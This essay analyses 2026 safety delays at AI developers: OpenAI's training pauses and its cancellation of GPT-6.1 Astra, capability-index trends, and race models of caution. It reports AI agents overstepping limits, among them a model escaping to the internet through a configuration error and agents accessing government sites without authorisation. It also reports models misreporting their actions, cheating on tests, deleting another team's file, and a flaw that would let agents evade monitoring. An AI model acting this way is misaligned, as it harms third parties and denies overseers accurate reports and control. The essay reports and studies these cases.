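OpenAI soon had to stop training again. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and, on the 20th, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, 23 days after restarting its largest RL run. If that run was still under way, it presumably stopped for a second time.

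The incident casts doubt on the August repairs. OpenAI had said its new network controls would prevent any single breach from giving a model unauthorised internet access. It was still introducing those controls in August, so it may not have applied them everywhere by September, or may have misconfigured some.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The pause also followed the company's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases on 28 September, while training was still stopped.

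OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI resumed training, without internet access, on 1 October.

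Using AI agents to look for weaknesses may help keep such pauses short. In eleven days OpenAI found several weaknesses, fixed them and regained enough confidence to continue, though that was probably too little time to find everything. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

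OpenAI was also still learning the extent of the problem. By late October, its review of past model activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. More findings like these could cause further pauses even if new models behaved well.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the second pause, because it was less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its own actions and asking before it went beyond its task. The company had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). That ability seems connected to its faults. OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behavior. Kobie reports that she also told journalists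 the company had to find the right line between keeping a model "within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task became difficult.

A persistent model looks for another way to finish a task when something blocks it. Users sometimes want this, but some blocks are there for a reason. If developers discourage the model from working around obstacles, it may give up too easily. They therefore have to teach it which obstacles it should work around, and it is hard to predict how long that will take.

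In early September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and reported that it never exceeded its limits in the test inspired by Hugging Face. By the end of the month, the company had rejected the next version for overstepping. Good alignment results for one model are evidently a poor guarantee of good results for its successor, even within the same generation.

Outside researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but drew different conclusions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He favoured slowing deployment while research continued, and warned that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of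 a single agent do not predict. But he acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield argued that "slowing down AI development isn't the point" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was pleased that a company would stop a release after poor safety results, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He added that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault, so developers need evidence that the improvement extends to new situations. The need for this evidence can affect how long a repair should take.

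OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface all on 17 November, according to Rojas, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gone to selected organisations first. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the new models, includes a section called "Blocker Deception". The name suggests a test of whether a model is honest when something prevents it from finishing a task. Dishonesty of that kind would be close to one of GPT-6.1's faults.

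If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days for its replacement, GPT-6.2, depending on the planned date. Even this may overstate the loss. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in mid-November, customers missed an intermediate version for a few weeks and got the next one on time.

### Dates, grounds and lengths

The lengths in the table should not be added together, because some of the delays overlap. OpenAI's summer pause contributed to Astra's late release, for example, and the hold on the company's largest run overlapped with both. The table also includes only delays that developers or journalists made public, so it may miss cases where a company quietly moved an unannounced date.

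| Delay | Grounds | Dates | Length | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Misuse, especially fake text | February to 5 November 2019 | Almost 9 months | Time from the model's announcement to its full release; no planned date |
| GPT-4 | General safety and alignment work | August 2022 to 14 March 2023 | Up to 7 months | Estimate; no announced date, and some of the time went into ordinary product work |
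| OpenAI's open-weight model | Further safety tests | Mid-July to 5 August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Measured against an announced date |
| General release of a Mythos-class model | Hacking ability | April to 9 June 2026 | About 2 months | Estimate; assumes general release in April without the restriction |
| RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Containment failure and rising hacking ability | Summer 2026 | 2 weeks | OpenAI's own figure for the pause |
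| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Security of training and evidence of alignment | Until 28 August 2026 | More than 2 weeks, less than 2 months | Estimate; assumes that the hold began after the July incident |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability and unfinished safeguards | Until 3 September 2026 | About 2 to 6 weeks | Estimate; no announced date |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Measured from the start and end of the pause |
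| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty about its actions and overstepping its task | Due October 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Never released; 17 to 47 days until its replacement | Estimate, based on a launch month reported by the press |

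## Did the delays of 2026 slow the frontier?

Between June and November 2026, the best public models improved faster than the trend of the previous two years, even though OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model. Progress might have been faster still without these delays, and a pause in training can take months to affect a released model.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Progress is hard to measure with a single benchmark, or standard test, because models soon score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general ability to its expected score. It estimates all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together, using the tests that different models have in common. A model needs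 results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

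Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. (A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.) The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. A previous Epoch AI estimate, covering the period from April 2024, was about 15 points a year.

### From 169 to 174

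GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra came out on 3 September. Fable 5.2 followed 67 days later, on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen by 2.6 points in that time. The actual gain of five points was about twice that, and would have taken more than four months at the trend rate.

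But the margin of error is large. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the June record holder, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either side of its score. If the two newer scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gain from 169 to 174 runs from about half a point to nine and a half. The trend's 2.6 points are well inside that range. The true range may be narrower, because the two models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and so share some of their errors.

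Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, even if the models stay the same. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points in the data behind Epoch's analysis of how long models keep the lead, while Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 in the trend data from 1 September.

Epoch also changed its method on 4 November, between the two launches. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. But the 14-point trend comes from the old version, so comparing it with a score of 174 mixes the two methods. Tim H (2026) criticises the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

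The strongest models are the hardest to place on Epoch's index, because a near-perfect benchmark score gives little information about how much better a model might be. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of the index. In that model, a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, implies an index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

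Even with perfect scores, Astra and Fable 5.2 would be a poor pair for judging the delays. The comparison begins on the day Astra's delay ended, and Fable 5.2 came from Anthropic, while the training pauses were at OpenAI. Longer intervals help a little:

| From | To | Days | Gain in points | Gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
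| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI only) | 133 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic only) | 153 | 11.5 | 5.9 |

All four gains are above the trend, including OpenAI's, which covers the summer pause. But the rows overlap, and Astra's score appears in three of them, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. Epoch expected the next record holder to score between 162.0 and 170.8 if it came out on 3 September, and between about 164 and 174 if it came out on 9 November. Astra was inside its range, and Fable 5.2 was at the top of its range. Two high scores in a row suggest that progress had sped up, but chance could also produce them.

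If progress did speed up, the speedup could have hidden a real loss from the pauses. The index can't show how well OpenAI would have done without them.

A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

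### Twelve weeks without a new record

The delay to GPT-6 Astra is easier to see in the dates of the records. Between the end of March 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the top of the index about every six weeks. After Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the next record was Astra's, 86 days later. That was the longest wait since early 2025. (It may have been slightly shorter, because Epoch's September data doesn't include Claude Fable 5.1, which was on sale by the time Astra came out.)

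No rival advanced the public frontier before Astra's release. The best of the July releases, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 161.6 and 161.1, slightly below Fable 5. If Astra was released two to six weeks late, customers probably waited about that much longer for a 6.5-point gain in the public frontier.

This delayed the public frontier, but only temporarily. At 14 points a year, two to six weeks of progress is 0.5 to 1.6 points. An index with an error of about three points per model can't detect a loss that small, so a small slowdown could have happened even though none is visible.

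The two-month restriction on Anthropic's Mythos models probably held the public back by less than two months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 161.7 on Epoch's general index, less than a point below what Fable 5 would score in June. For most of the restriction, anyone could buy a model of nearly the same general ability. That model may not have been as close in hacking ability, which was Anthropic's reason for the restriction. Epoch measures hacking with a separate index, which includes many tests that the general one leaves out.

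Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also limited the effect of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It came out eight days before OpenAI's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two roughly tied on the index. GPT-6.1 might have set a record in October, but unless it was stronger than both, that record probably wouldn't have lasted beyond 9 November.

Rivals usually catch up quickly. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If a developer holds back the world's best model for longer than that, another developer will probably advance the public frontier first.

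### What the developers had inside

On 6 October 2026, five days after its second pause ended, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

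OpenAI probably didn't train this model from scratch in five days. It must have had most of the model's ability before the pause began on 20 September, whether the model wrote the manuscripts before the pause or just after it. The public had only GPT-6 Astra at the time, so a model's release date can be a poor guide to when its developer reached that level. The pause may still have slowed OpenAI, which might have had an even better model by October without it.

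Anthropic had a similar gap. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later. If that was the same model, the public did not wait long for it.

OpenAI's research continued while customers waited for Astra. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) gives the company's own figures for mid-August, when it was still holding back its largest RL run. For every day its researchers worked, AI agents did 3.1 days of work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the top tenth used at least $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

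These figures suggest that research continued, but they count experiments regardless of size, and thousands of small experiments may not make up for a large one on hold. People also still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

### When training itself stops

A paused training run can delay every model that depends on it, but the public won't notice until one of those models would have come out. OpenAI's largest RL run was for future versions of Astra. If such a version takes six months to train, test and release, a hold in July and August 2026 will delay what customers get in early 2027. The length of that delay will be hard to determine because OpenAI never announced an original release date.

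OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which at the trend's pace probably set progress back by about one point on the index. The hold on the largest run lasted less than two months, so it set progress back by at most 2.3 points. Both estimates assume that every day of pause delays the final model by a day.

In practice, the effect of a pause could be smaller, because a developer can use the idle chips for smaller runs, safety research or serving customers, and its researchers can improve their plans for the large run while they wait. The effect could also be larger if staff have to repeat work or if other projects need the results of the paused run.

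Monitoring uses computing power permanently, so its effect is harder to compare with a pause. Suppose monitoring took 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, which is more than it really does. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company's spending on computing triples every year. If its computing power grows as fast, OpenAI needs about two months to add 20%. Monitoring would therefore set the company back by about two months in total, and the delay would grow only if monitoring took a larger share of computing power.

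Delays may well slow the frontier more in future. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing, and that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit general progress. If he is right, more delays will affect training, and past release delays will be a poor guide to how much they slow progress.

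### What the time bought

The case for waiting is that it makes the released models safer. The AI security company Gray Swan published relevant evidence in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and runs every variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still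 using, then finished without filing a report.

A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

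OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Cheating on such low-stakes tasks matters mainly because it points to larger problems (Cawley, 2026).

GPT-6.2's result is encouraging because the test checks for problems similar to those of GPT-6.1, which overstepped its tasks and wasn't always honest about what it had done. The agent that deleted the file and filed no report had both faults. But the result can't show that cancelling GPT-6.1 made GPT-6.2 better. Gray Swan tests released models, so there is no GPT-6.1 score for comparison. Even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, it might have produced the same GPT-6.2 in November. In that case, the cancellation protected customers from a worse model for a few weeks but didn't improve the next one.

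Anthropic's low rate is another reason for caution. Fable 5.2 did far better than most rivals, though no cancellation is publicly known to have preceded it, so other differences between developers matter.

Older results don't settle the question either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on hacking exercises with set limits. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. GPT-6.2's rate of 0.8% is much lower, but it comes from a different test. The institute asked models to find hidden information in a security test, which may prompt more cheating than Gray Swan's ordinary tasks do. To measure what the autumn's work achieved, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 the same test, and OpenAI would have to explain what it changed between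 them.

### Late for other reasons

Models are also late for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a new model may not be good enough. After o1 came out in December 2024, 104 days passed before Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record. That was longer than the wait for Astra, and no developer had announced a safety delay. OpenAI released a large new model, GPT-4.5, in that time, but it scored 137.6, five points below o1. A summer gap between records on the index is therefore not enough to prove that safety work was the cause.

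A shortage of chips can also delay a release. Epoch AI found in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Developers need chips to train a model and to run it for customers, so they may have to postpone a launch or limit access at first. From outside, either can look just like a cautious release.

The best evidence that safety caused a delay is a specific problem disclosed at the time and followed by a specific change. OpenAI reported both for GPT-6 Astra. It also described the problem with GPT-6.1, but outsiders don't know how capable that model was. If GPT-6.1 was only a small improvement, with GPT-6.2 a few weeks away, OpenAI gave up little by cancelling it.

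Governments can cause much longer delays than these. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

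The release dates in Epoch's data fit that account. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its usual gap is about six months. Another six months would be about three times as long as the longest safety delay of 2026. But Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level OpenAI had passed in March, four months earlier, so Moonshot could fall much further behind without slowing the public frontier.

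## How does competition affect the decision to wait?

A developer that holds back a finished model gives up sales now for a lower chance of a serious failure later. Waiting pays when

(risk before − risk after) × loss > weekly gain from release × weeks of delay

"Risk before" is the chance of a serious failure if the developer releases the model today, and "risk after" is the chance if it does more safety work first. The loss is whatever the decision-maker would bear if the failure happened. The weekly gain is the profit that selling the new model would add each week to what the old one already earns.

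In an invented example, a new model would earn its developer an extra $200 million a week and the safety work would take four weeks, so waiting would cost $800 million. If a failure would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, waiting pays only if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 4 percentage points. If the same failure would cost society $1 trillion, a cut of just over 0.08 percentage points would be enough to justify the wait for society as a whole.

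Many possible delays fall between those two figures. If four weeks of work would cut the risk by one percentage point, the company would spend $800 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million, while society would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. A company that considers only its own finances would release the model, even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited.

The developer can decide each week whether to wait another, instead of committing to all four weeks at the start. At these costs, another week is worthwhile for the company if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point, and for society if it lowers it by at least 0.02 points. The first week of repairs will often remove more risk than the fourth, so even a careful developer will stop waiting at some point.

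Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to within a percentage point, so a developer with a launch date to meet can justify a release by assuming a slightly lower risk. Nobody could prove that assumption wrong.

### When a rival is close

Competition makes waiting more expensive, because customers may leave for a better model and never come back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing those customers would cost the company $6 billion. If the company is eight weeks ahead, a rival may have only a 10% chance of overtaking it during a four-week wait. The expected cost of waiting then rises from $800 million to $1.4 billion, and to be worthwhile the wait has to cut the risk by 7 percentage points instead of 4. If the company is only two weeks ahead, the chance of being overtaken may be 80%. The expected cost is then $5.6 billion, and the wait has to cut the risk by 28 points.

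A delay shorter than a company's lead over its competitors does little more than postpone sales. Customers have no better model to switch to, and the company still has the best one when it launches. The company's losses rise sharply if the delay outlasts the lead.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was perhaps two to six weeks late in 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before it, on 1 September, according to 虎嗅网's *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026). In November, after OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2. OpenAI presumably didn't know either of Anthropic's release dates when it decided to wait. A developer can compare its models with those its rivals sell, but it can only guess at the models they haven't released.

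A rival also changes the benefit of waiting, which again differs for the company and society. If customers switch to another company's equally dangerous model, the danger to society hardly falls, but the company that waited has still protected itself, since nobody will sue it over a rival's accident. Society also doesn't lose most of the $6 billion that the company loses when customers leave, because that money goes to another company. Whether one company's delay helps the public therefore depends heavily on how safe the alternatives are.

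### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution rival teams would choose if they all wanted to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins.

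The winner's safety level is its chance of building a working AI rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium).

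The effect of a lead is clearest when every team knows the others' skill. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff from the leader's success is s × (1 − e). The two options are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

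With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, that maximum falls to 0.3. Doubling the gap doubles the maximum, until the leader can reach complete safety.

If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team has a smaller chance of winning while being careful. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with µ = 2, which means teams' skill can differ by up to twice the advantage gained from dropping every precaution.

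| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't be very cautious without risking its lead. The other patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

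Today's developers resemble the paper's teams in some ways. There are only a few of them, and they can judge from public benchmarks roughly how close they are to each other, so they are nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top. This is a problem for supporters of openness, because rivals can learn how hard they need to compete from what a developer publishes about its model's ability, though evidence about the model's safety needn't have that effect.

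But the paper describes a single race with one winner. OpenAI and Anthropic release AI models every two or three months, and the company in second place still has a large business. Losing one round does a company far less harm than in the paper's model, so developers should be able to be more cautious with ordinary releases. The paper's model fits better if a developer expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that the first company to reach that point stays ahead for good.

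The paper also treats developers as more responsible than they are, because it assumes that every team suffers the full harm of a disaster, while real companies would bear only part of it. In the paper's model, safety work only slows a team down, but some safety work also makes a product more appealing to buyers.

### How far ahead is anyone?

Most estimates put the leads between developers at weeks or months. The best public evidence is Epoch AI's record of which model led its index. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, quotes estimates that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in November. A critic of Anthropic expects a shorter lead when it would matter most (CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*).

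| Lead | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model before another took its place, spring 2025 to June 2026 | About six weeks on average | Epoch AI's index |
| One US frontier company over another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym |
| US frontier companies over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym |
| Anthropic, when it stops to work on alignment | Less than a month | CA23 |

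Amodei gave his figures to explain what Anthropic would lose by delaying. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. If a typical lead of "a few months" means three months, six weeks is about half of it.

This is a change from August, when Anthropic saw no need to slow down as OpenAI had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks OpenAI's own safety problems slowed it by about six weeks this autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without losing much ground, since each company falls less far behind by waiting when the other is also delayed, even if they never discuss it.

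Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend its computing power on the next stage of their training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. A third commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it.

### What the pressure is worth

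Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, or about $1.9 billion a week. Delaying a model puts only part of this at risk, because customers keep paying for the old one. But with revenue at this level, a major release could plausibly add on the order of a few hundred million dollars a week.

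A delay could cost shareholders more than a few weeks of sales. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share offering, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). If a delay lowered that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, equal to 75 weeks of the invented gain of $200 million a week. No such fall is known to have followed a safety delay. Executives could still worry about one, which can happen on any trading day once a company is public.

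Developers also have to keep paying their bills during a delay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed to its deals for $500 billion in computing power. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business. They are, but Anthropic needs a steady supply of models that people will pay for to fund deals of that size.

The fear of losing customers is harder to measure. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Monthly chatbot subscribers can switch easily, but a company that has built software around one model has to test a replacement first, so it is less likely to leave over a delay of a few weeks.

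Demand for a model can also exceed what its developer can supply. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that soon after Astra's launch, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of the model was straining its computing capacity. A developer short of computing capacity loses fewer sales by waiting, since it couldn't have served every customer anyway.

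OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. A company has reasons to stress how much it gives up by being cautious, so this statement is weaker evidence than lost sales or a lost contract would be. Still, it is consistent with the timing, since Anthropic set the next record on Epoch's index.

### Spending a lead on safety

If a lead gives a developer time to be cautious, a careful developer has a reason to get ahead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a plan based on this idea for a world where governments fail to agree on a long global pause. Under the plan, the most safety-minded companies stay as far ahead as they can. Shortly before AI becomes superintelligent, they stop and use their lead for alignment research, with help from their most advanced models. They finish just before a less careful company would overtake them. Alexander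 calls this "burning the lead" and admits that it is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan if the race can't be stopped.

A month of research with a very capable AI might achieve more than a month of research today, so it makes sense for a company to save its lead over competitors until it has such an AI. But a company that follows this plan has a reason to keep its delays short now, so that it still has a lead later.

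In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's place at the frontier on different grounds, arguing that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that safer practices are possible. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others.

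Amodei acknowledges a tension, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field. As evidence that Anthropic has handled it well, he lists choices that cost the company money, including holding back Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and blocking biological misuse so aggressively that it presumably annoys some customers. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the choices.

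Anthropic has also argued that a pause would reward cheating because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations).

RogerDearnaley uses a numerical example to argue against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic believes things will go well 80% of the time if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% of the time if someone else does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The calculation changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, a figure invented here. Stopping first would be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of bringing about that pause.

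The argument therefore depends on guesses about how much safer one company is than its rivals and how likely those rivals are to follow its example. A company is a poor judge of its own relative safety, since every developer can believe that it is the responsible one.

### What the critics say, and the replies

CA23 objects that the strategy requires a lead and that, on current evidence, Anthropic will have less than a month of one. CA23 credits Anthropic with well-behaved models and with probably improving its competitors' safety practices. But it describes the company's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, pausing, and then gambling on a "pivotal act", meaning a decisive step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei's own figures for the lead are also shorter than the strategy needs, since three months is little time to solve a problem that researchers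 have worked on for years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even the lead over China is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any US lead would allow. Alexander's plan doesn't really contradict this, because he also prefers a long global pause and proposes using up the lead as the fallback. The dispute is over how much a company should prepare for the fallback if doing so makes the pause less likely.

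Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he isn't sure whether it can be morally right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

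On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and condemns its "reckless attempt to amass power". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to Hendrycks and his colleague Hiscott. The signatories include Nobel laureates, safety researchers, people who want AI to go faster, and people who run their own AI companies, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

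When the center announced the statement, one of its three charges was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting such AI to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Amodei's November essay partly answers this charge by proposing speed limits on self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and they would delay Anthropic by even less than that, since it can do other work with the old models in the meantime.

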